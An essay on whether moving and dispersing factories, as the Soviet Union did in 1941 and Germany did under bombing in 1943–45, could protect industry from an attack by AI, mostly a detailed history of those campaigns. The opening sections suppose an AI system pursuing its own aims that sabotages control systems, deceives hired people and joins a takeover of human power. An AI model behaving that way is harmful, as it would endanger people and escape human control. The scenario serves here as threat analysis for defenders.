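# Would Moving and Dispersing Factories Protect Industry from an Attack by AI?

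## The question and the five conditions relocation depends on

Two ways to protect a country's factories from attack are relocation, which means dismantling a plant and restarting it somewhere safer, and dispersal, which means spreading production over many sites. Governments have used both against bombers and invading armies, most famously in the Second World War. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 enterprises out of the path of the German army, and from 1943 Germany broke up its aircraft plants into hundreds of small workshops under Allied bombing. Weapons output rose afterwards in both countries.

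Some people reason that if industry survived the attacks of 1941–45 by moving and spreading out, it could survive an attack by an AI system in the same way. They have in mind an AI system that pursues its own aims, not the orders of a government or a criminal gang, and that disables factories, power supplies or transport. It could break into control systems, the computers that run physical equipment in a factory, power station or waterworks. It could also use drones and robots, or people it had hired or deceived. In accounts of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humans, the attackers vary widely in strength, from a single system far cleverer than any person to hundreds of millions of systems, each about as capable as a skilled office worker.

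The inference assumes that moving and dispersing kept the factories going, rather than something else that happened at the same time. It also assumes that whatever made these defences work against armies and bombers would be present in an attack by AI. The wartime record is encouraging because German industry recovered far faster than the Allies had expected. The American investigators who followed the armies into Germany called its recuperative powers "immense" in a summary report reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987). But the record may also be a special case, because the attackers had to bring explosives or troops to every site, never had enough of either, and sometimes left a target alone for months.

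### Four defences

People who talk about industry "moving and dispersing" usually mean a mixture of four defences, which protect production in different ways and fail for different reasons.

Relocation takes a plant out of the attacker's reach. Moving it leaves the country with the same number of plants and stops production during the move, so the only benefit is that the new site is safer than the old one.

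Dispersal by duplication means that two or more sites make the same thing, so that one can carry on without the others. Horace Gilbert's 1946 article *The Air Offensive Against Germany* describes German aircraft works that had two production centres for each part, as insurance against a bomb hit. If each of two plants independently has a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing both is one in a hundred. But two plants that run the same software, or buy a vital part from the same supplier, can stop on the same day. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and where it applies the second plant adds little protection. Duplication also costs money when there is no attack, because one plant can replace the other only if it has spare capacity.

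Dispersal by splitting puts the stages of one process in different places, with wings in one town, fuselages in another and final assembly in a third. Each site is small and hard to find, and a single hit destroys less equipment. But the finished product needs every stage. Suppose a process has ten stages at ten sites, each with a one-in-ten chance of destruction. The chance that all ten survive is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. A single plant facing the same one-in-ten risk would have a 90 per cent chance. Splitting matches those odds only if each small site is about a tenth as likely to be destroyed as the single plant, or if each stage has a duplicate somewhere else. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) describes a shift from complete production lines at several plants to subassemblies that sometimes came from workshops several hundred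 miles apart. The German plan for the split industry also called for more than one source of each part.

"Dispersal" can also mean spacing out buildings within a single factory site, and Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* covers this alongside dispersal between sites. Spacing limits the damage that a bomb aimed at one building does to its neighbors, but it doesn't help if an attacker cuts the one power line that supplies them all.

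Repair in place means leaving a plant where it is and rebuilding it after an attack. This works better than photographs of bombed factories suggest, because a lathe can survive a roof falling on it. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that crews could often dig heavy machinery out of the rubble and run it again fairly soon, though motors and electrical controls suffered badly, especially in fires. Germany repaired plants, dispersed production and drew on idle capacity all at once. Gilbert credits quick repair and extra shifts with much of the recovery in fighter production after the raids of February 1944, so dispersal doesn't explain all of it.

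### The five conditions

Relocation depends on all five conditions: enough warning time, equipment that can be moved, working transport, a hinterland to move to, and an attacker that is limited in how much it can hit at once and how often it can return. The other defences depend on some of them.

Warning time is the time between learning of a threat to a site and losing the use of that site. More warning helps only if somebody acts on it at the right moment. Harrison (2008) observes in *Industry and the Economy* that, during the Soviet evacuation, moving factories too soon reduced the country's production and morale, while moving them too late meant losing everything. Defenders can track an advancing army, but an intruder inside a control system may give no sign until the machinery stops. In that case there is no warning time, and relocation never begins. Duplication and repair depend less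 on warning, provided that the second plant and the spare parts already exist.

Whether equipment can be moved depends on how it is installed. A crew can unbolt a machine tool, such as a lathe or mill for cutting metal parts, put it on a railway wagon and bolt it down elsewhere. German aircraft makers could even move their assembly jigs, the frames that hold parts in position while workers join them, because the jigs were not set permanently into the floor. A plant made up of connected pipes and vessels is much harder to move. The summary report that Air University Press reprinted describes Germany's synthetic oil plants as too large and complex to break up easily. Engineers could move or rebuild almost anything given several years, so what matters is whether they can do it within the warning time.

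Relocation depends on transport both to move the plant and to supply it afterwards. The move often happens when others need the same trains. Soviet railways had to take military supplies to the front and dismantled factories in the opposite direction, and Harrison describes growing shortages of wagons and of labour to load them. Once relocated, a plant needs similar deliveries to before, over a longer distance. If its production stages are split between sites, half-finished goods also have to travel between them every week. Dispersal made German factories harder to hit but more dependent on the railways, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that "dispersal defeated itself" once the transport system failed and the assembly points could no longer get their components.

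A hinterland is territory the attacker cannot reach, with enough power, workers and transport to run the moved plants. The Soviet Union already had some of these resources, since the industrialisation of the 1930s had created new industrial zones beyond the range of German bombers, as *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* recounts. Even so, Harrison finds that the receiving regions were largely or entirely unprepared for what arrived, and some factories that left in 1941 still stood idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. Which territory is out of reach depends on the attacker. Distance protects a plant from bombers, but moving it 2,000 kilometres makes it no safer from an attacker who works through computer networks if it keeps the same remote connections and software flaws.

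An attacker with unlimited capacity would defeat all of these defences. They depend on limits to how much the attacker can hit at once and how often it can attack again, and the second limit is easier to overlook. The American investigators found that no single attack had put an indispensable German industry permanently out of action, and concluded that "persistent re-attack was necessary." Ball-bearing works that had a four-month pause between attacks recovered, while the synthetic oil plants, which the bombers kept attacking, did not. The number of sites an attacker can hit at once matters most for duplication, because a spare plant helps only if it is still running when the first one stops.

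### The timing sum

Several of these conditions come together in a simple calculation. Restart time is the time from switching a plant off to reaching useful output at the new or repaired site. For a move, it includes dismantling, the journey, reassembly and the slow weeks in which workers get the line running properly. Cover time is how long stocks and other plants can meet demand without the missing one. A relocation succeeds without a shortage if

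dismantling time ≤ warning time, and
restart time ≤ cover time.

A hypothetical factory makes 100 water pumps a week, all of which its customers need. It has four weeks' warning. Dismantling and loading take three weeks, so the factory passes the first test with a week to spare. The journey takes two weeks and reassembly takes seven, so the restart time is 3 + 2 + 7 = 12 weeks. The warehouse holds 400 pumps, and a second factory elsewhere can raise its output by 50 a week. Customers therefore take 100 − 50 = 50 pumps a week from the warehouse, and the stock lasts 400 ÷ 50 = 8 weeks. For the last four weeks before the restart, customers are short 50 pumps a week, or 200 in all.

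If the managers run a second shift during the spare week, they make 200 pumps, ship 100 and add 100 to the stock. The stock is then 500, which lasts ten weeks. If the second factory can also supply ten more pumps a week, the stock falls by only 40 a week and lasts twelve and a half weeks, just long enough. German aircraft plants similarly built up a stock of parts before they dispersed.

Small changes in the other direction do more harm. With two weeks' warning instead of four, there is no extra shift and a third of the machines stay behind, possibly including one that the whole line depends on. If the attack also stops the second factory, a stock of 400 lasts four weeks instead of eight. The stock is also a target. According to Atomic Archive's account of nuclear war, an enemy can aim at stockpiles if it knows where they are.

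Companies already do a version of this calculation for floods, fires and bankruptcies. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a model built for the carmaker Ford. It compares a supplier's "time-to-recover" (how long it needs to return to full function after a disruption) with the "time-to-survive" (how long the rest of the system can carry on with no loss while that supplier is out). Time-to-recover is a little stricter than restart time, which only runs until the site produces useful output. The model removes one site at a time, then works out the best use of the remaining stocks and alternative suppliers. Many of Ford's suppliers had a time-to-survive of less than a week. Annette Clayton, the head of Schneider Electric's North American business, told MIT News that the company had raised its stocks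 wherever time-to-recover exceeded time-to-survive, and had used the same figures to decide where it needed duplicate suppliers.

Estimates of both recovery time and cover time tend to be too optimistic. Suppliers may overestimate how quickly they will recover, so Simchi-Levi and colleagues start from time-to-survive and ask for better recovery estimates only where time-to-survive is short. Recovery can also take far longer than the stoppage that caused it. Purdue's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) reports, from work with the car-parts maker Denso, that a ten-day interruption at a semiconductor wafer plant could mean six to twelve months of recovery. Cover time can be shorter than expected because a supplier that fails one customer has probably failed several, and all of them then turn to the same backup.

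The effect of an attack also depends on how often the attacker returns. Suppose the pump factory stays where it is, and each strike stops it completely for a four-week repair. If strikes come every twelve weeks, the factory works two-thirds of the time. If they come every five weeks, it works one week in five. If they come every four weeks or more often, it never works. Relocation prevents these repeated stoppages only if the attacker cannot find the new site or cannot reach it.

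Simchi-Levi and colleagues argue that the damage from a disruption often depends on how long it lasts and not on what caused it. On that view, the calculation works as well for a cyberattack as for a flood or storm, but an intelligent attacker can choose which sites to disrupt. They examined 4,534 sites that supplied or belonged to Ford, using disguised company data. Losing any one of 2,773 of them (61 per cent) would have cost Ford no vehicles at that moment, while losing any one of 408 (9 per cent) would have had a very high impact. A disaster that struck one site at random would therefore have had a 9 per cent chance of hitting one of the 408, whereas an attacker that had worked out the same list would have had no reason to hit any other site.

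## The Soviet evacuation of 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. By mid-autumn its armies had taken Kiev, besieged Leningrad and come within reach of Moscow, and much of the Soviet arms industry lay in their path. Harrison (1992) explains in *Barbarossa* that officials had talked before the war of building up arms production in the interior, but it was always cheaper to expand in the south and west, where the factories already stood.

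They had no working plan for moving those factories either. Soviet doctrine held that the army would stop an invader at the border and carry the war onto enemy soil, and by the late 1930s suggesting that an invader might get any further had become treasonous. *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, which draws on regional archives, mentions older projects that named factories to move inland from the border areas. But the historian Mikhail Mukhin concludes that in June 1941 there was no comprehensive plan for evacuating industry, or even just the arms industry, so officials had to improvise.

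### One factory, from order to railway wagon

On the second day of the war, according to Harrison, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank works in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third day he ordered the evacuation of the main rolling mill for tank armour, at Mariupol, and set up a council to organise the wider evacuation and decide which enterprises would move, how and by when. In practice a few senior leaders made many of these decisions on their own authority, while the state planning agency, Gosplan, went on issuing plans for factories that had already been captured or evacuated. The aircraft ministry had its own programme covering about 100 sites. According to VVS Air War, a blog on Soviet aviation, small suppliers left first and the main assembly plants later, unless the Germans were already close.

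The Stalin Automobile Plant in Moscow, known as ZIS, made trucks for the army and later received orders for T-60 light tanks. Pyankov and Sushkov (2024) reconstruct the plant's unusually well-documented move from the archives, almost day by day, in *Evacuation of Moscow Automobile Plant named after Stalin during Great Patriotic War*.

On 16 July the ministry in charge of ZIS proposed sites for it in the Urals and western Siberia. It wanted to move enough duplicate machinery to make 100 trucks a day, and asked for 5,800 railway wagons and for special flatcars that could carry 100 tonnes, which may have been counted in the 5,800. Nine days later Gosplan turned the plan down because aircraft, weapons and ammunition plants had already claimed the buildings. It gave the ministries three days to agree on other sites, but they took until October. In August three of the plant's engineers wrote to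 Stalin to complain that the question had dragged on for a month and a half. The director, Ivan Likhachev, sent staff out to look for space, and they found some customs warehouses at Ulyanovsk on the Volga, which the foreign trade ministry didn't want to give up.

The State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, ordered a partial evacuation on 11 October, and workers began taking the plant apart on the night of 15 October. At first the railways sent too few wagons, about 60 a day against a target of at least 150. Later there were more wagons than the crews could fill. On 26 October, 557 empty wagons were waiting, but the crews loaded only 206 against a target of 300 because heavy machinery was slow to load. They missed the target on every recorded day from 20 October to 14 November. By 15 November they had sent off 7,460 of the 7,687 pieces of equipment on the ministry's list. Dismantling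 and loading the equipment had taken one month, after almost three months of argument over where the plant should go.

The trains then got stuck. Some stood for 10 to 16 days on the Moscow ring line or 50 to 100 kilometres outside the city. Officials reported that wagons often went to whoever was best at getting them rather than to the most important factories. The State Defence Committee did not settle on a plan for ZIS until 30 November, six weeks after loading began. The plan split ZIS into four plants, with engines at Miass, truck chassis and tanks at Ulyanovsk, forgings and pressings at Chelyabinsk, and bodies and carburettors at Shadrinsk. By 5 December the plant had dispatched 5,747 wagons, of which about 980 had arrived. Some of the machinery had left by river on barges that froze in on the way, and the plant could not empty two of them because it had no tractor to haul the loads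 to the station.

By then the Red Army had stopped the Germans outside Moscow. On 6 January 1942 the committee ordered truck production to restart there, and trains began to carry machinery back. Likhachev later counted 12,800 pieces of equipment sent away and 4,500 returned. In hindsight, the plant would have lost less production if it had stayed in Moscow. Pyankov and Sushkov do not accept this as a criticism of the evacuation, because nobody in October could be sure that Moscow would hold, and if it had fallen the country would also have lost the machines and many of the skilled workers.

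### How long the restarts took

ZIS became four new plants and a restored old one, so it has no single restart time. Restart times for the tank works are clearer, but they vary a great deal. The Kharkov tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Fassbender, in *The Transfer of Soviet Factories During World War II*, mentions another, unnamed Ukrainian works that delivered its first 25 tanks from the Urals about three months after it moved. Some factories still had no workers at the end of 1942, a year or more after they left.

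Some factories restarted quickly by ignoring normal practice. In the autumn of 1941 a factory at Chelyabinsk needed a press to stamp out parts for tank turrets. Setting one up took four to six months in peacetime. The managers set a target of 17 days and brought in camp beds and food so that the crew could work without the usual breaks. The press was running within two weeks. Elsewhere workers installed machinery before the factory walls went up.

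A factory restarted most easily when it could merge with an existing one. Factory 23 in Leningrad, which built LaGG-3 fighters, began its evacuation on 9 July, less than three weeks into the war. About 3,600 of its more than 7,000 workers went with it to Novosibirsk in Siberia. There it merged with Factory 153, a former maker of mining equipment that had been building fighters since the late 1930s. The site already had workshops and people who knew how to build aircraft, and according to VVS Air War, the combined works was producing LaGG-3s that summer. Factory 153 built 16,878 aircraft between 1941 and 1945, the third most of the 34 Soviet factories listed in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000).

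### Counting the factories

The Soviet Union is usually said to have evacuated 1,523 large enterprises. Edwards, in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, gives this figure for 1941 and 1942 together. Harrison puts more than 1,500 in the first wave alone, which lasted until the end of 1941, and adds a smaller second wave during the German advance on Stalingrad in 1942. Mukhin counts 1,350 large defence enterprises that moved in the second half of 1941. Fassbender suggests the total might reach 50,000 if it included small workshops.

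These figures differ partly because historians have not agreed on what to count. ZIS, for example, left Moscow as one enterprise and became four in the east. Archivists in Chelyabinsk found that 329 enterprises, or parts of enterprises, had restarted in the southern Urals, many more than historians had assumed. The historian Marina Potiomkina, who has surveyed the Russian research, wants historians to agree on a stricter method before they weigh the successes against the failures.

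The amount of equipment moved is a better measure of the evacuation's scale than the number of factories listed. Harrison estimates that the evacuation took a million wagonloads and moved up to one eighth of Soviet industry's assets. Nearly half of the factories went to the Urals, and most of the others to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and Central Asia.

According to Edwards, estimates of the number of people who moved range from 17 to 25 million, including civilians with no connection to the factories. VVS Air War says that 10 million workers travelled with the plants, which is hard to believe because Harrison puts the whole country's industrial workforce in 1940 at under 14 million. ZIS planned to move 15,000 employees but moved about 6,900.

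### What the move cost

Soviet arms output fell in the last months of 1941 because a large part of the industry was on trains and could not produce anything. Aircraft deliveries fell from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter to barely 1,000 a month in the fourth. Over the same period, output of the two main modern tanks, the medium T-34 and the heavy KV, fell from 540 a month to 400. In December the aircraft industry met 39 per cent of its plan, and the makers of aircraft engines met 24 per cent of theirs.

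The rest of the economy did worse. Harrison (1994), in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*, quotes an official report that put industrial production at the end of 1941 at half the prewar level. Production of ball bearings, cable and rolled nonferrous metal had almost stopped, and daily rail shipments had fallen to a third of their prewar level. The evacuation caused only part of this. The Germans had captured mines, steelworks and farmland, and the government had stripped civilian industry of workers and materials to supply the arms plants, which then ran short of metal and electricity themselves.

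Many plants passed the first test in the timing sum, since crews got the machinery out before the Germans arrived. The second test requires stocks and other plants to meet demand until the moved factories restart, and the aircraft figures show that they fell far short. In a typical week at the worst point that winter, front-line units lost a sixth of their aircraft and a tenth of their armoured vehicles. No stockpile could have covered that for long. Harrison calls it the worst moment of the war, measured by the gap between what the army needed and what it received. It came during the battle for Moscow, and the army had to get through it with what it had. If it had lost Moscow during the shortage, many of the relocated factories would have restarted too late to help.

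### What stayed behind

The evacuation saved machines far better than it saved the industries that supplied them with metal. Fassbender writes that 64 steel plants in the Donbas, the coal and steel region of eastern Ukraine, came under threat in 1941 and that the Soviets saved only 17. His essay ends with a list of general histories but gives no reference for these figures, so they remain unconfirmed. It is also unclear what "saved" would mean for a steel plant. Between 19 August and 5 September, workers removed the machinery from the large Zaporozhstal steelworks, further west on the Dnieper, but they could not move blast furnaces by train.

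The national figures are consistent with a heavy loss, whatever the exact count. Between the first and second halves of 1941, supplies of pig iron, crude steel and rolled steel fell by as much as half. Tank and aircraft production recovered the next year, but the output of basic industrial materials and power stayed at between a third and a half of prewar levels throughout 1942. The arms factories coped by taking a larger share of the smaller supply, and the defence industry's share of the country's rolled steel rose from 13 per cent in 1940 to 49 per cent in 1942. Stalin ordered the destruction of whatever crews could not remove, so the steelworks left behind were useless to both sides for some time.

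### Where the recovery of 1942 came from

Soviet factories built about 6,600 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1941 and 24,700 in 1942. Output of combat aircraft rose from 12,400 to 21,700, and output of guns tripled. By the last quarter of 1942 war production was within 5 per cent of its wartime peak. The relocated factories were only one source of the increase, although people who cite the evacuation as proof that industry can survive by moving usually have these figures in mind. None of the historians cited here estimates how much each source contributed.

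The moved plants mattered most in aircraft. Harrison reports that the eastern share of the aircraft industry rose from 7 per cent in 1940 to 77 per cent in 1942, a bigger shift than in any other branch of arms production. At least three of the eight largest aircraft factories had moved: Factory 18 from Voronezh and Factory 1 from Moscow, both to Kuibyshev on the Volga, and Factory 387 from Leningrad. Together they built about 44,600 aircraft between 1941 and 1945, or 31 per cent of the total. That overstates their weight a little, because Factory 387 mostly built the small U-2 biplane and the other two were already producing before they left. (VVS Air War credits Factory 18 with three quarters of all Il-2 ground-attack aircraft. Harrison's table gives it about 15,100, or some 42 per cent of the Il-2s from the three main factories.)

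Many of the evacuated plants also took over existing works at their destinations. *Factories and shipyards*, a numbered list of Soviet defence plants, records that Factory 1 absorbed an aircraft plant at Kuibyshev. Machinery from the Kirov works in Leningrad went into the Chelyabinsk tractor factory, which became the centre of tank building in the Urals. It makes little sense to ask what share of those tanks came from the evacuation, because the factory would have built far fewer without the Leningrad machines, and the machines might have stood unused if there had been no factory to put them in.

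Ammunition production relied much more on converting civilian factories. Shells are simple to make, and the army needed more of them than a few big plants could have supplied. In 1943 about 646,000 people worked in the ammunition industry, two fifths of them for agencies other than the ministries in charge of arms production. Conversion also came sooner. In the third quarter of 1941, before most of the evacuated plants had restarted, munitions production was already two to three times its first-quarter level. Harrison attributes this to spare capacity, longer hours and civilian factories that had made weapons parts before the war.

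Each worker also produced more weapons. Munitions output eventually reached about four times the 1940 level, while the number of people in specialised munitions work nearly doubled. Harrison compares the Soviet Union with Germany, which had a similar number of industrial workers and higher productivity, and argues by elimination that the Soviet lead came from mass production, meaning fewer models, longer runs and interchangeable parts. Soviet managers had imposed these methods in the 1930s, despite resistance from craftsmen who preferred to adjust designs as they went. Workers who had learned the methods in Leningrad could therefore use them after moving to Siberia.

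The evidence suggests that the evacuation was necessary for the recovery in output of modern aircraft and tanks, but much less so for shells. Foreign aid was still small in 1942, at about 5 per cent of the resources available to the Soviet economy. It doubled in the next two years, and Harrison thinks that without that aid and the victories at Stalingrad and Kursk, the country could not have kept up its war effort for more than a few months beyond the middle of the war. The 1942 output figures therefore come from an economy that had saved its arms industry but was close to collapse elsewhere.

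### The five conditions in 1941

Officials could follow the German advance on a map, and a factory's warning time depended mostly on how far east it was. Factories near the border had days, while ZIS had 16 weeks between the invasion and its evacuation order. The government wasted a good deal of this time. Mukhin blames organisational errors for delaying the mass evacuation of arms plants until October, so the trains from Moscow all left in the same few weeks. Elsewhere, the order to leave came too late, or local officials fled instead of carrying it out. At Zaporozhye, home of Zaporozhstal, several factories had to pack up with fighting close by.

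The most important equipment for making aircraft and tanks could be moved by rail, including machine tools and, with the right wagon, even heavy presses. Coal mines could not be moved. Transport was slow and chaotic, but it never failed completely because the Soviets kept control of the lines east of Moscow.

The industrial zones of the 1930s gave the evacuated plants somewhere to go, but the zones were poorly equipped and did not have enough workers. In the first months of 1942 the aircraft ministry alone had 215,000 unfilled jobs. The Germans could not reach the plants, because their army stopped short of the Volga region in 1941 and the Urals lay beyond the range of their bombers, though Ukrainian drones have struck the Urals in the present war.

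All five conditions held without a plan, though some only just. Harrison calls the evacuation "an act of inspired improvisation" and, citing Sanford Lieberman's 1983 article, credits people lower down as well as the leaders. Workers and local managers often acted before instructions came from Moscow. In about six months, under attack and with little preparation, the Soviets moved roughly an eighth of their industry. Anyone who expects people to cope with an unforeseen attack on industry can fairly cite the evacuation.

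But they were improvising with things that had taken years to build. The eastern factories already existed, and industry was used to mass production. Most workplaces had some kind of plan for switching to war work, though not for evacuating. The state could also compel people to a degree that few governments could match, and hungry civilians and forced labourers bore much of the hardship. Even so, the improvised system worked badly enough that the leadership replaced it with more orderly planning at the end of 1942. Improvisation made up for the lack of an evacuation plan, but it would have made little difference if the Germans had been able to reach factories as far east as Chelyabinsk.

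The type of threat also shaped what the Soviets built in the east. If an invading army captures a factory, its owner loses it at least until someone recaptures the town, so moving it is worthwhile even if that means losing three months of output. Once the factory is further away than the army can march, it is safe and can be as large as its managers like. Bombers, by contrast, damage a factory and leave, so the owner can repair it, and moving it somewhere still within their range may gain little.

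Because the Soviets were fleeing an army, they had no need to disperse their factories in the east, and they largely concentrated production instead. Harrison cites the historian Richard Overy's finding that three giant factories built two thirds of all Soviet tanks during the war. Eight of the 34 aircraft factories built 77 per cent of the aircraft. This concentration allowed long production runs and low costs, but it also meant that a bomber force with enough range could have attacked most tank and aircraft production by targeting a few factories.

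## German factories under bombing, 1943–45

Germany had no equivalent of the Urals, where factories could stay out of bombers' range. British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941 persuaded Kurt Tank, the head of the aircraft maker Focke-Wulf, to move production to four towns further east, beyond the range of bombers based in Britain. On 9 October 1943 American crews flew their longest raid to date and wrecked the assembly plant in one of those towns, Marienburg in East Prussia. In November, bombers from new bases in Italy hit a large fighter factory near Vienna. As bombers reached further, almost nowhere in German territory was safe, and managers had to make their factories harder to hit or quicker to repair.

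The same air forces attacked three German industries with very different results. Ball bearing output fell sharply and then recovered, with no visible harm to the war effort. Aircraft output was two and a half times as high in 1944 as in 1942, though it would probably have risen further without the bombing. Synthetic oil output collapsed and stayed low until the end of the war.

Most of the evidence is in the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) and its separate volume on aircraft. The Survey's teams inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, interrogated thousands of Germans, and found government records. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, describes the American team as independent and well staffed, but adds that it relied heavily on expert opinion and narrative to determine causes. The Survey's output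 figures are therefore more reliable than its explanations of them.

### Ball bearings

Tanks, submarines and aircraft all needed ball bearings, which let shafts turn with little friction. About half of German output came from factories around one town, Schweinfurt in Bavaria. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later said he had warned Hitler in September 1942 how much depended on the town. Hitler responded by ordering more anti-aircraft guns, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids*. The first raid came eleven months after the warning, which was enough time to move some of the machines, but about half the industry was still at Schweinfurt.

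On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and the town's output of bearings in September was 35 per cent of its earlier level. If the rest of the industry carried on as before, Germany lost about a third of its bearing output. On 14 October, 228 bombers attacked and badly damaged the factories again, but 62 of the bombers were lost. The Americans could not sustain losses on that scale, so they suspended deep raids without fighter escort, and Schweinfurt was not attacked again for four months.

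During the pause, the German government put one official in charge of the recovery, with first claim on workers and materials. Crews recovered machines, which were damaged far less than the buildings around them, and managers began to spread production to other sites. Designers altered equipment to use other kinds of bearing, or none. Manufacturers drew on their stocks of bearings, and bearing factories that had not been bombed increased production. By the autumn of 1944, bearing output had returned to its old level despite further raids.

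That is a restart time of about a year, far more than the 12 weeks that was too long for the imaginary pump factory. Germany avoided a shortage because its cover time was also long. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

Bearings from abroad may have helped German industry withstand the bombing. Golson, in *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?*, estimates that the Swedish bearing industry provided about 58 per cent of German supplies. That figure includes its subsidiaries inside Germany, which Allied bombers could reach, so the share from neutral Sweden was smaller.

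American planners had expected far more from the raids. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) traces this expectation to the economist Wassily Leontief, who had worked out how to measure how much each industry buys from every other. If every product always needs the same number of bearings, then losing a third of the bearings means losing a third of the tanks. In 1962 the economist Mancur Olson argued that these proportions were not fixed. Germany had had more than enough bearings before the raids and had used many of them for inessential purposes, so the government could save the remaining supply for weapons.

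Suppose a country makes 90 crates of bearings a week, 50 for weapons factories and 40 for everyone else, and then loses a third of that output, leaving 60. If every user takes the same cut, weapons factories get about 33 crates and weapons output falls by a third. If weapons factories are supplied first, they still get 50 crates and everyone else gets 10. *Economic Warfare*, a column by Harrison reprinted by Naked Capitalism, adds that Germany also took workers and capital from less important industries to rebuild essential ones at dispersed sites. In Olson's account, dispersal was another kind of substitution.

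A British survey team tried to measure how well substitution protected the war industries by comparing output from April 1943 to June 1944 in 21 heavily bombed towns and 14 almost untouched ones. Output rose in both groups, but total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 per cent short of the others. War production fell only 6 per cent short, and the gap narrowed over time. Harrison notes that the detailed work remains unpublished and that the team may have prejudged some of its findings. The comparison would also overstate the national loss if factories in the untouched towns took over work from the bombed ones, and understate it if they ran short of parts from the bombed towns.

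Substitution works only while there is something less important to give up. German civilians bore most of the loss, and Harrison and Voth argue that the economy kept considerable slack until 1944. After that, the government had less and less to take from civilians, and eventually war production fell too.

### Aircraft

In the second half of 1943, Allied bombers dropped about 5,000 tons of bombs on 14 aircraft plants. Monthly deliveries of the Messerschmitt 109, the standard German fighter, fell from 725 in July to 357 in December, partly because plants stopped work to disperse and partly because bad weather delayed test flights. In the last week of February 1944 the Americans dropped another 3,636 tons on the industry, and over the following weeks they hit every aircraft plant they knew of. Even so, Germany delivered more aircraft in March than in January. It delivered 39,807 in all of 1944,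 compared with about 15,600 in 1942.

In an article for Outlook India, John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist and one of the Survey's directors, later attributed the increase partly to the relocation of plants and machinery and partly to more determined management. The Survey's aircraft volume puts less weight on relocation. Before 1944 most plants worked a single shift, so in theory half of them could have replaced the output of the other half by running two. The government had also ordered a large increase in production in August and October 1943, months before the heaviest raids, and the materials were already on their way. The bombers mostly hit final assembly, so parts and unfinished aircraft piled up. In March 1944 a new emergency body, the Fighter Staff, worked through that backlog with a 72-hour working week, extra rations and threats to send managers to Dachau.

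Germany did not order the general dispersal of its aircraft industry until February 1944. In 1942 the Air Ministry had finished a study of how to disperse the whole industry, but the High Command disliked such a defensive plan, and industrialists thought it costly and inefficient. Officials planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and had reached about 300 when the war ended. Engine makers went from 51 plants to 249 between April and August 1944. The workers usually moved with their machines, which limited the loss of output.

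Dispersing production to small plants took extra labour, time and building materials. Karl Frydag, the industrialist who chaired the government's main committee on aircraft, estimated that dispersal required 20 per cent more workers, to move, inspect and keep track of parts. There were too few experienced supervisors for all the plants, and toolmakers had to equip every new branch while also replacing what the bombs had destroyed. The aircraft maker Junkers said that moving its engine production into tunnels had set output back by three months. According to Harrison and Voth, German industry relocated 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, and the moves took more than 70 per cent of the available construction materials.

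The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that bombing kept Germany from building about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, a period in which the industry reported making 53,000. On those figures, bombing reduced production by about a quarter. The Survey attributed roughly half of the loss to damaged plants and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that came with it.

The estimate compares actual production with official plans, so it is reliable only if the plans were realistic. Frydag told the Survey that the industry could have met them if it had not been bombed, but he had an obvious reason to say so. The Survey complained that senior Germans spent their interrogations blaming others. The even split between damage and dispersal is also only the Survey's best guess.

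Dispersal reduced German output by 9,000 aircraft, but the plants would have suffered more damage if they had stayed together. The Survey thought Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft without dispersal. On that view, the aircraft saved roughly offset those lost, but dispersal also used construction materials and put extra load on the railways. Earlier dispersal might have worked better, because managers could have spread the disruption over the quiet years, when the plants had spare capacity.

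Many of the new aircraft achieved little. German generals said they had only 80 operational planes to oppose the Normandy landings in June 1944, and the Survey could not establish what had happened to most of the fighters that the factories delivered that summer. Some probably sat on airfields without fuel or pilots, and the production figures may have been inflated.

### Linked stages and the railways

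The German planners wanted more than one source of every part because duplicate sites made production more likely to continue. With one site for each stage, the ten-stage process described earlier had only a 35 per cent chance of keeping every stage running. With two, a stage stops only when both its sites do, which happens one time in a hundred. The chance that all ten stages keep running is then 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90 per cent.

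This works only if each site can use parts from any other. With two separate chains of ten stages that cannot share parts, the chance that at least one survives whole is just 58 per cent. Most German aircraft makers kept their parts interchangeable by setting up their production jigs from a shared set of master jigs. In May 1944 bombers knocked out the plant at Posen that was Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies. Officials supplied the company's assembly lines from the reserves of two other firms, Arado and Fieseler, while Posen's work restarted in dispersed workshops.

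The calculation leaves out deliveries between sites. A product made in ten stages at ten sites needs nine deliveries. If each delivery has a 99 per cent chance of arriving in a given week, all nine arrive in 91 per cent of weeks. At 95 per cent the figure drops to 63 per cent, and at 80 per cent to 13 per cent. Duplicate factories do not protect against failed deliveries if they all depend on the same railway. Stocks at each site can cover late deliveries for a time, and Harrison notes that dispersed plants had to carry larger stocks.

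The German railways had spare capacity when the war began, and they met demand until the summer of 1944. In September and October the Allies attacked them far more heavily. Germany loaded about 900,000 freight wagons in the week ending 19 August 1944, 700,000 in the last week of October, 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the week ending 3 March 1945. The canals, which had carried about a quarter of all freight, failed as well. In October a bomb set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne and blocked the Rhine.

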